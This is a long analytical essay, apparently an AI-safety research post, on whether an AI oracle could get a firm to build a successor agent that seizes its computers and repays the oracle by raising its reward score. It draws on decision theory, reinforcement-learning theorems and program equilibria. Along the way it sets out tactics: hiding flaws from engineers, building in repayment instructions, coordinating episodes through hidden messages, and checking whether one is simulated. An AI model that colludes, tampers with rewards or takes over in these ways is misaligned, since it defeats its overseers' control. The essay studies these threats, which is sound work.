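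Oracles could be arranged in a long series by how closely they reason about the agent. The first knows only that designs with a certain kind of memory usually repay, the last simulates the agent line by line, and each one in between reasons in slightly more detail than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a functional successor switches from repaying nothing to being willing to give up perhaps half its power, although the oracles on either side of that point are almost the same.

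MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about when two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. It computes something different if its users read the sign as we do, but the same thing in another notation if they read it the opposite way. In his view, only the users' reading settles which it is, and the same would go for whether the oracle's forecast and the successor's decision come from the same procedure.

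In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a related problem. The functional agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a false supposition, so "If my procedure output 'refuse', the firm would never have built me" would be true, but so would "If my procedure output 'refuse', the firm would have built me anyway". Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that refuses, which is at least possible.

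Demski answers that functional decision theory was meant as an umbrella term and is vague partly by design. He says that updateless theory has a clear standard of success, at least for single-player problems, and that other theories also run into trouble when the agent is a program that can prove things about its own actions. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help the oracle much. Even if the oracle knows that its successor follows functional decision theory, it can't predict repayment without also knowing whether the successor would count the oracle's forecasting method as a computation of the successor's own procedure.

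### The engineer's question and the agent's

Schwarz has a simpler objection to the theory's recommendations. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and no future blackmailer will learn of it. A functional agent refuses, as Fiona did when the demand was $1,000. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

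He thinks the case for functional theory concerns which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it does well over its lifetime, rather than what the agent should do now. Even the best rule to build in depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might punish functional agents and reward causal ones. An engineer could also build a causal agent that cares about others, which would cooperate in many of the cases where a functional agent would.

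MacAskill draws a similar distinction using chess. Checkmate is the standard for having won, but a player needs other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill would use causal decision theory to assess both acts and characters. On this view, it is right to be the kind of traveller who pays the driver, but paying is still the wrong act once the traveller is in town.

The oracle has the engineer's role in this deal, and it wants a successor that pays so that it gets its reward. It can't use MacAskill's distinction to predict whether it will get such a successor. A successor with a firm enough disposition to pay will do so, which causal theorists will call a mistake, but one that considers which act is right and accepts the causal answer will refuse. The oracle therefore needs a successor that will still be disposed to pay after reasoning about whether it should.

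One commenter objected to Schwarz's argument that if predictors never err, the situations in which functional agents do worse can't arise. Schwarz answered that they can, because his predictors are very reliable but fallible. He granted that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he would rather compare how agents do in each decision problem, however it came about. Refusers win on this comparison, which is made per agent built.

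The LessWrong user dxu argued instead that the person facing the blackmailer might exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that the decision to pay or refuse determines whether that person is real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. A successor that the oracle had simulated in detail could be less sure that it is real.

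### The cut-off in time

A causal successor that rewrites itself might still repay later helpers, though not the oracle. Suppose, for example, that the oracle gives its design on 10 January, the firm starts the agent on 1 March, and the agent gets its first chance to rewrite its decision procedure on 2 March. Two other parties will later consider lending it computing time. Each will lend only if it predicts that the agent will repay, and neither can force it to.

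| Who helps | Date of the forecast | What the forecaster examines | Does the rewritten agent repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle | 10 January | The original design | No |
| A bank | 1 April | The rewritten agent | Yes |
| A supplier | 1 June | A copy of the original code, saved on 1 March | No |

On 2 March, the bank hasn't yet examined the agent. If the agent rewrites itself to repay banks, the bank will see this in April and lend, so the rewrite causes the loan. But the oracle made its forecast seven weeks earlier, and no rewrite can change it now. A rule of repaying the oracle would only cost the agent c, so the agent adopts a rule of repaying the bank but not the oracle.

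The supplier makes its forecast after the bank does, but uses a copy of the code from before the rewrite. The agent treats what that copy would do as independent of what it writes on 2 March. It expects the supplier to make the same decision either way, so it has no reason to bind itself to repay. The date of a forecast matters only because it affects whether the rewrite can change the information used to make the forecast.

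Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides. It would do best to become an agent that refuses, because the researcher could foresee this from the original code and would not release the virus. A causal AI won't do so, because it regards the researcher's forecast as beyond its control. If it is certain that the virus is coming anyway, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse, since refusing costs $50 million more than paying.

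They also describe an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If a causal agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it can first rewrite itself only after the copying, it doesn't, even though its preferences are the same, because it treats the copy's decision as separate. From the moment it first runs, the successor is in the same position toward the oracle as the agent that gets its chance only after the copying.

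Arbital's reference page *Son of CDT* describes the agent that a causal agent would write as its replacement. In Newcomb's problem, the replacement takes one box if the predictor examined the replacement itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the replacement's maker and worked out what the maker would write. The cut-off is the moment the replacement is written, and any further agents it creates have the same cut-off. A causal successor therefore couldn't be expected to repay the oracle through its helpers either.

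None of this applies to a rule of repayment that the oracle writes into the design, because for a causal oracle in January, repayment is still in the future. The cut-off is an obstacle for the oracle only if the successor starts out causal and then rewrites itself. That might happen if engineers drew up the designs and the oracle only chose one.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that people hardly ever face this problem, because nobody predicted them in enough detail to matter before they could commit to such a rule. The successor is a rare exception, since the oracle may have studied its code before it ran.

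The successor may also have little reason to enforce the cut-off. Excluding the oracle saves c but adds a clause to the rule. If repayment means changing one number in a database, c is tiny, and a successor with even a slight reason to prefer a simpler rule would repay the oracle along with everybody else.

### Debts to makers

If the successor should repay the oracle for having it built, people might have similar debts to whatever made them. *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a post on LessWrong, develops this into two puzzles. In one, a trustworthy being offers you two boxes with $100 in each, and you may take both or only the second. It then reveals that you were created by Prometheus, a god who looked through blueprints for human embryos and made only those he expected to take one box. Taking both boxes has no consequences beyond the extra $100. The successor faces the same problem, with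 the $100 in the first box as the repayment.

The other puzzle replaces Prometheus with evolution, which the post calls Azathoth. People exist because their ancestors had children. The post argues that if people should take a single box to please Prometheus, they should apparently also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating or murder. Its author found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute the argument.

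Several commenters pointed out that evolution doesn't forecast or model anyone's decisions, and that people who choose not to have children don't make their own past existence less likely. One commenter compared the case to the smoking lesion. An agent that follows functional decision theory smokes in that case, and it can ignore evolution for the same reason.

Another commenter assumed a 95 per cent chance that you will make the same choice about children as your parents. Since you exist, your parents certainly had children, so the commenter concluded that you can choose as you like and lose nothing. This argument proves too much because, as the post's author replied, the same reasoning would have you take both boxes whenever you can see the million. A causal theorist would accept that conclusion, but a functional theorist would not, and so needs the narrower answer about forecasts.

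That narrower answer doesn't help against Prometheus, who does make forecasts. One reader made the case more extreme by imagining that Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If he is right 99.99 per cent of the time, about 10,000 people will choose mutilation for every one who takes the money. The reader would still take the money, already knowing which kind of person he was. By the earlier formula, a functional agent would give up to 99.99 per cent of what existing is worth to it, so it would accept mutilation if a mutilated life were still sufficiently better than never having existed.

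Human parents fall somewhere between evolution and Prometheus. Suppose a couple is 1 per cent more likely to have a child who would look after them in old age than one who wouldn't, because they can foresee the child's decision. By the formula c/V < 1 − q/p, a child who follows functional decision theory would look after them only if the burden were less than about 1 per cent of what existing is worth to the child. But parents usually base such expectations on family resemblance or on how they plan to bring the child up. Neither depends on the child's later reasoning, so the child would have no reason of this kind to look after them.

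Schwarz offers a case that involves no forecast. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children. A commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice, since the earliest one had no such father. Schwarz answered that his version doesn't require the father's choice to match the son's for certain, and that he saw no statistical sense in which agents who follow the theory do better in it. Those agents are more likely to exist, so the two sides again disagree about whether to count people who were never born.

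The firm also made the successor. Its engineers built it because they expected it to buy supplies and leave their computers alone. On the functional argument, the successor has reason to meet this expectation only to the extent that the engineers could distinguish an agent that would meet it from one that wouldn't. In the example they could hardly tell the difference, so p and q are nearly equal and the successor has almost no reason to do what they expected. The functional argument therefore implies that the successor owes more to whichever maker can better predict its behavior. Anyone who finds that an odd basis for a debt has some reason to doubt that the successor owes the oracle anything, although the oddity doesn't refute the argument.

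### What reinforcement learning would teach the successor

People may train a successor by reward, and get whatever way of deciding results, rather than choose its decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such training produces when rewards depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its acts. In one example, careful driving might look best for a self-driving car in a trial where other drivers don't know what to expect, but once those drivers learn that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them.

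Bell and colleagues study value-based learners. These agents estimate the future reward from each act in each state, update the estimates from experience, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. A policy is ratifiable if every act the agent takes under it is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent follows that policy.

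Newcomb's problem shows how this can go wrong. Let p be the probability with which the agent takes one box. In Bell and colleagues' version, one box is worth 10p on average and both are worth 5 + 10p. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The learner ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

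The successor's problem has the same form. Suppose power is worth 10 to the agent, repaying the oracle takes away 2, and the oracle's forecast is right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that always repays comes to power in 90 per cent of episodes and averages 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. An agent that always refuses comes to power in 10 per cent and averages 0.1 × 10 = 1. But each time the agent is in power, it gets 10 for refusing and 8 for repaying. A value-based learner compares those two numbers and learns to refuse.

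The theorem assumes that the agent's policy settles down, that the agent eventually chooses the act with the highest estimated value almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate. Bell and colleagues show that the common learning rules produce accurate estimates when the agent keeps one table entry for each state and act, never stops exploring, uses suitable learning rates, and faces rewards and transitions that change smoothly with its policy. The theorem extends to neural networks only if their estimates also become accurate.

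If the agent stops exploring, a weaker result applies, which requires only that the acts it keeps taking be equally good. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this requirement. A successor that rarely tried refusing during training could therefore keep repaying without learning that refusing gets it more.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects to find you in, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose between them at random with equal chances. An agent that nearly always picks the city that currently looks better can't do this, so it keeps switching. This doesn't happen with repayment, because refusing is better by 2 under every policy.

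Bell and colleagues also note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the actual act with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The agent then learns that taking one box is followed by more money. The successor still wouldn't repay, because it knows before it acts that it has power, and refusing is then always followed by a higher payoff.

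The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly and are commonly used to train language models. The simplest of these methods would still teach the agent to refuse. It makes an act more likely when higher reward follows it, and the agent never gets to refuse in episodes where nobody builds it, so those episodes can't discourage refusal. The result changes if the oracle forecasts by simulating the agent and training also rewards the simulated decision. Saying "repay" in the simulation then causes the agent to gain power, so it learns to say it. Whether it also repays once it has power depends on whether it can tell that situation from the simulation.

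Whether an agent repays can also depend on who assigns its rewards. Oesterheld (2019) considers an overseer who rewards an agent according to how good the overseer expects the result of its act to be. The overseer uses a decision theory to estimate the result, and the agent uses its own to seek the reward. An overseer who thought that travellers should pay their drivers could reward an agent for paying, even if the agent reasoned causally.

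More recent work tries to build learners that avoid the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements agents that do so in simple Newcomb-like problems. These agents plan for the lowest expected reward that their beliefs allow. A learner that compared whole policies in the successor's problem could discover that repaying averages 7.2 and refusing averages 1.

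For this to happen, the training would have to include the episodes in which nobody built the agent. In any case, developers are unlikely to train a purchasing agent on thousands of deals with oracles. The agent would more likely face the question for the first time in July, with habits learned from other tasks and whatever its training data contained about paying for favors already received.

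## The view that repayment needs no special decision theory

A causal successor keeps everything because repaying requires it to give something up and brings about nothing it values. If either of those conditions changes, it can repay and still reason causally. It might care about the oracle's reward, either slightly and by accident or because the oracle designed it to. Its design might leave it no choice. Or it might suspect that it is still inside the oracle's forecast, in which case repaying would bring about something it wants very much.

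### When repaying costs almost nothing

In a January 2026 post for Redwood Research, Mallen applied Parfit's hitchhiker to a single AI whose goal changes from one action to the next. Reinforcement learning often strengthens each action according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. An AI trained this way might come to care only about the return on the action it is currently taking. Such an AI would need many actions to take over. Once it controlled the reward system, it could reward any of its actions, but it would have no interest in rewarding the earlier ones that helped it gain control. Mallen says that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal agents, which don't repay each other in such cases.

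Mallen still thinks it quite plausible that the actions would collude, because whichever actions already control the reward system would give up almost nothing by repaying. A little regard for the earlier actions would be enough, as would a rough habit of making very good deals when they require little sacrifice.

The purchasing agent could reason in the same way. Suppose it values power at 100 and would lose 0.0001, a millionth of that, by changing the oracle's score. It will repay if it values the oracle's high score at more than 0.0001.

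The obvious objection is that a low cost is not a reason to repay. A purely selfish causal agent prefers 100 to 99.9999 just as surely as it prefers 100 to 80. Mallen's argument is consistent with this, since it relies on the agent having some regard for its helpers, and a low cost only reduces how much regard it needs.

It also leaves open why the agent would single out the oracle. Countless favors would each use only a millionth of the agent's power, and it won't do all of them. A mild reluctance to alter old records would be enough to stop it from changing the score, if that reluctance outweighed its regard for the oracle. When repayment takes so little of the agent's power, minor motives determine whether it repays, and an outsider would have trouble predicting them.

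Minor motives may matter more after a takeover. Mallen expects AIs that seek reward to have other motives mixed in. Some of these AIs would always act as though they were in training, however strong the evidence that they weren't. Others would give their other motives more weight as they became confident that nobody was about to modify them. In July, when it has control and the repayment is due, a successor of the second kind would be most free to act on a slight regard for the oracle.

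A Redwood Research post from March 2026 gives a reason to doubt that any regard would survive training. It argues that AIs that seek reward on the current episode will probably act as causal decision theory recommends and break commitments that don't bind them. If such an AI also cared about reward in other episodes, it would sometimes give up reward in its own, and training would gradually remove that tendency.

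How much of this tendency training would remove probably depends on how often it makes the AI lose reward. An AI that gives another episode's reward a thousandth of the weight of its own will make a sacrifice only when the other episode gains more than a thousand times what its own episode loses. Such opportunities must be rare in ordinary training, so training would have little to correct. I expect it to remove strong regard for other episodes but leave very weak regard, which is all that Mallen's argument requires.

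The claim that training produces causal agents has exceptions as well. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that training has this effect because it picks each action at random from the AI's policy, so the action usually carries no information about its surroundings. If two copies of an AI shared the same random draws, they would always act alike, and training would reward them for cooperating. The commenter conceded that nobody trains AIs this way. A more realistic worry was that an AI could notice that its actions carry no such information in training but do in deployment, and reason differently once deployed.

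How much the successor loses by repaying also depends on when it repays. Mallen is describing agents that already have full control. In July, the purchasing agent has held the firm's computers for only two months, and an engineer might notice the altered score. If there is a 2 per cent chance that this would expose the agent and make it lose everything, repaying carries an expected loss of 2, which is 20,000 times the earlier figure. The agent could wait until it is secure, but the oracle's score may be final by then, and the agent could repay only with simulated reward.

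Even so, the oracle doesn't need to be confident that its successor will have the necessary regard. With the well-hidden design, it needs only about an 8 per cent chance of repayment. The possibility that the successor has a little gratitude, or a habit of settling small debts, might be enough. It would not be enough for the costly design, where the oracle needs an 83 per cent chance.

### A successor that wants the oracle to do well

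An oracle that writes the whole design can make its own reward one of the successor's goals, so it doesn't have to hope that the successor happens to care about it. The successor will then raise that reward because doing so serves its goals. For example, the design might include an automatic version of the overseer in Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency*. If that overseer gave high scores for raising the oracle's reward, a causal agent that sought high scores would raise it.

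The oracle might get the same result by recommending that the firm build the agent from a copy of the oracle's model. Another Redwood Research post from March 2026 discusses AIs that seek reward for a larger "self", such as all models that share weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the agent inherited that goal, it would count the oracle's score as its own.

In either case, there is no longer a bargain. The hitchhiker gives up money he would rather keep, but this successor gives up nothing, because raising the oracle's reward is part of what it wants. The oracle doesn't have to offer it anything either, since it could design an agent that cares only about the oracle's reward and has no other aims for the oracle to serve. The oracle is then setting a goal, as any designer does, and r is just the chance that the agent acquires the goal and keeps it.

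When an oracle can design its successor freely, this seems to me a more serious danger than the bargain, because it doesn't depend on any disputed theory of rational choice. An oracle that could build in obedience would have little reason to rely on gratitude. The bargain matters only when something stops the oracle from choosing the successor's goal.

The firm's engineers would presumably reject an agent whose stated objective was to raise the oracle's score. They might accept one whose objective was to cut costs, even if it would pursue that objective so single-mindedly that it had reason to take over the firm. The oracle could get the cost-cutting agent built, but it would have to rely on that agent choosing to repay it.

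Limits on what the oracle is asked can also prevent it from giving the agent a goal of repayment. The firm might set the agent's objective itself and ask the oracle only for a memory system or a training schedule. A low-bandwidth oracle that picks one of eight designs can't write a goal into any of them.

An oracle can still pick the design that seems most likely to repay it. The LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that situations like the hitchhiker's have selected for people who can treat an act as worth doing, and feel that they should do it, even when it can no longer cause any benefit. An oracle choosing among designs would apply the same sort of filter. But if one design in a hundred would produce enough regard for the oracle, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that a list of eight contains one. An oracle that can search a thousand designs is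 almost certain to find one.

A successor that passed this filter could look just like a functional agent, which repays because of how the oracle made its forecast. But if the record shows that the oracle chose the design by tossing a coin, the functional agent has no reason to repay, while a grateful agent still does. The grateful agent will stop repaying once that means giving up more than it values acting on its gratitude, however good the forecast was.

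### A commitment fixed before the agent runs

The oracle could build one action into its successor instead of changing the successor's goals. The design might include an instruction to set the oracle's score to the maximum as soon as the agent controls the firm's computers, and the agent would carry this out without deliberating. A traveller who follows causal decision theory could bind himself to pay while still in the desert, but the successor doesn't exist early enough to bind itself, so the oracle has to do it through the design.

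Such an agent would pay, as an updateless agent would, but it is not updateless. In July, an updateless agent works out that repaying was the best policy, and it can do the same in situations its designer never imagined. It can also conclude that it owes nothing, for example because the oracle was only guessing. The bound agent just follows its instruction, so it would pay even after a bad forecast, and it would hand over half its power if instructed to. But if the firm had moved the scores to another database in the spring, the bound agent might change a number in the old one and leave the oracle unpaid.

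Philosophers disagree about whether a decision theory is at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it is not. On that view, causal decision theory is not to blame when a driver abandons a traveller who had no way to bind himself. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham finds that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and suggests rejecting it. The oracle can ignore the dispute because it needs the successor to stay bound, whether or not anyone approves of the successor's decision theory.

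The difficulty is keeping the agent bound to repay. In the earlier timetable, the agent can rewrite itself from 2 March, but repayment falls due only after it takes control in May. Deleting the instruction would save it c and have no other effect, so a causal agent that noticed the instruction would delete it during those two months. The binding holds only if the agent doesn't find the instruction or can't change it before it repays. The oracle could put the instruction in a separate program that waits for the right passwords and then edits the score, but the agent might find and disable that too.

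The oracle could also design the agent so that it doesn't want to delete the commitment. If the agent's goal is to save money without breaking any commitment, and deleting a commitment counts as breaking it, then deletion goes against that goal. So does trying to delete it, even if a failed attempt would leave the agent no worse off. The commitment would then be a built-in goal, which the engineers would be as likely to notice as any other.

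Even a weak commitment is more likely to last if the repayment is small. Suppose that each time the agent edits its own code, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking something and losing everything. If power is worth 100, the expected loss from an edit is 0.001, which is ten times what the agent would lose by changing the oracle's score. A causal agent with no regard for the oracle would therefore leave the instruction to repay in place, but it would delete the instruction if repaying meant losing 20.

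### When the successor might be the forecast

Armstrong notes that even an agent using causal decision theory can act much like one using functional decision theory when it doesn't know which of several copies it is. It only has to ask which policy would be best for all its copies to follow.

The successor needs only an ordinary causal calculation. Suppose again that the oracle forecasts by simulating the agent as it would be in July, and gives the firm this design only if the simulated agent repays. An agent that finds itself in power may be the simulated one. If so, its decision is a cause of everything the real agent goes on to do.

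Let f be the chance the agent assigns to being the forecast. Assume that it wants the real agent to have power, and that it expects the real agent to repay. If it is the forecast, deciding to repay gains it V − c. If it is the real agent, repaying costs it c. So it should repay when

f(V − c) > (1 − f)c,

which simplifies to

f > c/V.

If power is worth 100 to the agent and repaying means giving up 20, it has reason to repay when f, its probability of being in the simulation, is above 0.2. An agent that knows there was one simulation, and can't tell it from reality, might reasonably put f at about one half. If repaying means giving up only a millionth of what power is worth, an f just over one in a million is enough. So even an agent without the regard that Mallen's argument needed has a reason to make a small repayment.

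*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a similar uncertainty that people create on purpose. A principal, the person deciding whether to use an AI, gives it N tests before the real task and makes it forget each one. Each time, the AI chooses between the principal's favorite action and its own without knowing whether the task is real. An AI that shares the principal's aims is unaffected, but one with different aims has conflicting incentives. An oracle that simulates its successor nine times creates the same uncertainty. If the successor thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the ten runs, f is 0.9. If the oracle gives the design only if all nine simulated agents repay, and the successor expects the others to repay, it should be willing to give up as much as 90 per cent of what power is worth.

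If an agent would refuse to repay, a good oracle would probably have rejected its design, and the real agent would not exist. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has evidence that it exists only in the oracle's forecast, which gives it more reason to repay.

The calculation depends on the simulated agent caring what happens to the real one. Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself. It and a perfect copy, in separate places with identical surroundings, can each either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. If the AI follows causal decision theory, it has no reason to send the million even if it doesn't know which copy it is, because taking the thousand leaves it richer either way. Similarly, a successor that wants reward only for itself gains nothing by repaying if it is the simulation in the oracle's forecast,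 because the real agent will enjoy the power after the simulation has ended. A successor that wants more paperclips in the world does have a reason to repay, because it doesn't care who makes them.

The successor could rule out being the forecast if it knew that the oracle had only studied its design and never run it. But a record of January's session can't prove this, because the oracle could have put a false record into its simulation. A note from the engineers telling the successor that it is the real one wouldn't help either, since an accurate simulation would include the same note.

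Better evidence would be something that the oracle could not have computed in January. If somebody published the factors of a number far too large for the oracle to have factored in April, the agent could quickly check them by multiplying. The agent could also wait, because an oracle that had a day to answer is unlikely to have simulated a year of the agent's life, though the oracle might treat a long delay as a refusal. Neither method gives certainty, since a simulation can interfere with the agent's arithmetic or its sense of time. That may not matter when the repayment is 20, because the agent only has to get f below 0.2. When the repayment is a millionth of its power, the agent has to get f below one in a million, and it would lose less by repaying than by gathering that much evidence.

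Some agents might never consider whether they are being simulated. The blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) lists ways an AI could fail to be deterred by the thought that it is in a simulation designed to discourage bad behavior. It might destroy the world before considering the idea, or its way of reasoning might lead it to reject the idea outright. The same could happen with repayment. A successor that assigns zero probability to being a forecast has no reason of this kind to repay, however many times the oracle simulated it.

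### Debts to thousands of episodes

The example so far assumes that a single session produces the whole design, but a complicated agent would more likely come out of many. Suppose the firm asks the oracle 5,000 questions about different parts of the agent and scores each answer as a separate episode. If several of the answers together let the agent take over, whom does it owe?

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises a similar question about deals between people and AIs. It is unclear whether a person's deal with one instance of a chatbot is also a deal with the underlying model, or whether it binds any other instance. It is similarly unclear whom the successor should repay. If the oracle cares about reward for every model with its weights, rewarding any one session repays them all. If the oracle in each episode cares only about that episode's score, the successor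 would have to repay each of the 5,000 episodes separately.

Those creditors might leave the work to each other. Mallen describes this as a free-rider problem among the actions of a single AI. If every action gets the maximum return after a takeover, whatever it contributed, but each runs its own risk of getting caught, the AI has an incentive to hold back in each one. Once in control, the AI could try to reward each action according to how much it helped, but it might judge this badly.

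With the earlier figures, much depends on the payment rule. An honest answer scores 0.8, a loaded one scores 0.79 if the agent fails, and repayment raises either score to 1. Suppose that the agent has a 60 per cent chance of gaining power if all 5,000 episodes help, that each episode contributes equally to that chance, and that the agent is certain to repay.

| Whom the successor pays | Expected score for helping | Expected score for holding back |
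|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| Only those that helped | 0.916 | 0.800 |
| 90% of helpers and 50% of the rest | 0.903 | 0.860 |
| 90% of both | 0.903 | 0.908 |

If the successor rewards every episode, whether or not it helped, an episode that doesn't help reduces the chance of a takeover by only about one part in 8,000, and it avoids the penalty for a loaded answer if the takeover fails. Each episode does better by being honest while the others help, so none helps. Helping becomes worthwhile again if the successor can identify its helpers even roughly. Identifying them may be difficult, because an answer that hides its purpose from the firm's engineers may also hide it from the successor.

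An oracle has less reason to hold back when every contribution is essential. If the takeover needs twelve particular flaws, each from a different episode, an oracle that leaves out its episode's flaw prevents the takeover and loses its repayment. It will still hold back if it doubts that the other eleven flaws will be included.

Redwood Research expects AIs with separate selfish goals to find a way to pool their efforts if they need to. An occasional instance with larger ambitions might promise the others a reward, perhaps in hidden messages. The others would probably believe the promise as long as a takeover looked feasible, because keeping it would require so little. Oracle episodes that can't exchange messages would each have to guess what rule the successor will use to reward them.

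The episodes have little reason to expect a strict rule from a causal successor. Paying all 5,000 episodes 0.0001 each costs it 0.5, or half of one per cent of what its power is worth, and investigating 5,000 old sessions might cost more. Refusing to pay free riders would have been useful in January, to make every episode help. By July each episode has either helped or not, so a causal agent would exclude the free riders only if that saved it something. It might therefore pay everyone out of slight regard for its makers, and episodes that foresaw this would have held back.

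## Whether an oracle could tell which kind of agent it is designing

An oracle that hopes for repayment has to judge in January what its successor will do in July, and views on repayment differ mostly over how well it could do this. The functional argument gives a successor a reason to repay only if the oracle could distinguish it from an agent that would refuse. Causal theorists think the successor should refuse however good the forecast was, but an oracle that could recognize causal agents would design a different kind of agent. Even an agent that repays out of gratitude, or because its design leaves it no choice, is useful only to an oracle that can tell it apart from agents that would keep everything.

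### What the oracle supplies

How much the oracle can find out depends on what the firm asks it for. If the firm wants complete source code, the oracle can examine nearly everything that will decide whether the agent repays, except what the agent learns later. It can check a short program line by line. But if the program is mostly billions of trained weights, the oracle could have all of them and still not know what they do. It would probably have to run the agent in a simulated July, including months of the firm's emails, and hope that the agent acts as it would in the real one.

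A training recipe reveals less about the agent. It might specify the network's size, the kind of data and what to reward, but the resulting agent also depends on the firm's own files and on the random numbers that set the starting weights. Unless the oracle can run the training itself, it can only estimate what share of the agents trained this way would repay. A functional successor wouldn't count such an estimate as a forecast of its own decision.

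A recipe that relies on trial and error may also push the agent toward refusing to repay. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that learns by occasionally acting at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft may do the agent no harm, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as a one-off. Stealing therefore looks profitable to the agent, although an agent that stole routinely would never get the job. A successor that occasionally refused to repay at random could draw the same mistaken conclusion about refusing.

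If the firm asks only for research advice, the oracle learns very little about the agent that engineers will build. It might recommend a longer memory or a promising line of research, but the engineers would then make hundreds of decisions that it can't foresee. Its estimate of whether that agent will repay it can hardly be better than its estimate for capable agents in general.

An oracle that picks a design from a list can't change the designs, and how much it knows about them depends on what the engineers provide. If they attach the full code of eight designs, the oracle may know as much about each one as if it had written it. If they provide only a title and a paragraph for each, it knows little more than when it gives research advice. Suppose one workable design in five would repay the oracle. Eight unrelated designs would then have about an 83 per cent chance of including at least one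 that would repay. Designs from the same team are likely to resemble each other, which makes it more likely that all eight would repay or that none would.

### Choosing a design that can be checked

Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no program can examine arbitrary source code and always decide correctly whether the code would repay. The same is true of any other property of what programs do, unless every program has it or none does. Because the theorem is about arbitrary code, it leaves open whether an oracle could reliably test the particular agent it is designing.

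But the oracle can discard every design it can't analyse and offer one whose behavior it can prove, such as an agent that cannot alter its built-in instruction to repay. The oracle can do this even though there are other programs that nobody could ever classify.

If the oracle designs only agents simple enough for it to check, they might be worse at purchasing or at taking over computers. But if the oracle can hide the flaw well, it can give up most of the agent's chance of gaining power in return for guaranteed repayment.

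A proof also covers only the agent's program. It can show that the agent will send a command to change the score when its input indicates that it controls the computers, but not that the input will be accurate or that the command will reach the right database. So even an oracle with a proof should put the chance of repayment somewhat below 1.

### Programs that read each other

A proof can replace prediction even when each party's decision depends on the other's. The standard setting is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

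*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes the solution that the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. The players choose programs instead of moves, and both choose one that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz called the pair a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recounts his proof that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the worst the other could force on it. A successor that repays a thousandth of its power and one that repays half could therefore each be part of an equilibrium. The theory doesn't determine which one the oracle is designing, so the oracle would have to check.

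Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because two programs that follow this rule will defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. The rule is also useless to an oracle whose successor is a different sort of program. Running the opponent to see what it does isn't a general solution either, since two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both problems with a program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If those axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

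It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first one cooperates and B the statement that the second one does, and let □ mean "Peano arithmetic proves that". Anyone who reads the two programs can see that

□A → B and □B → A.

If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program will find its half of that proof and cooperate. Therefore

□(A and B) → (A and B).

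By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, whenever the axioms prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", they also prove the statement itself. As just shown, they prove this conditional for "A and B", so they also prove that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both get 2.

Mutual defection would have been just as consistent. It doesn't happen, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

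The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can also cooperate when they use different axioms, within limits.

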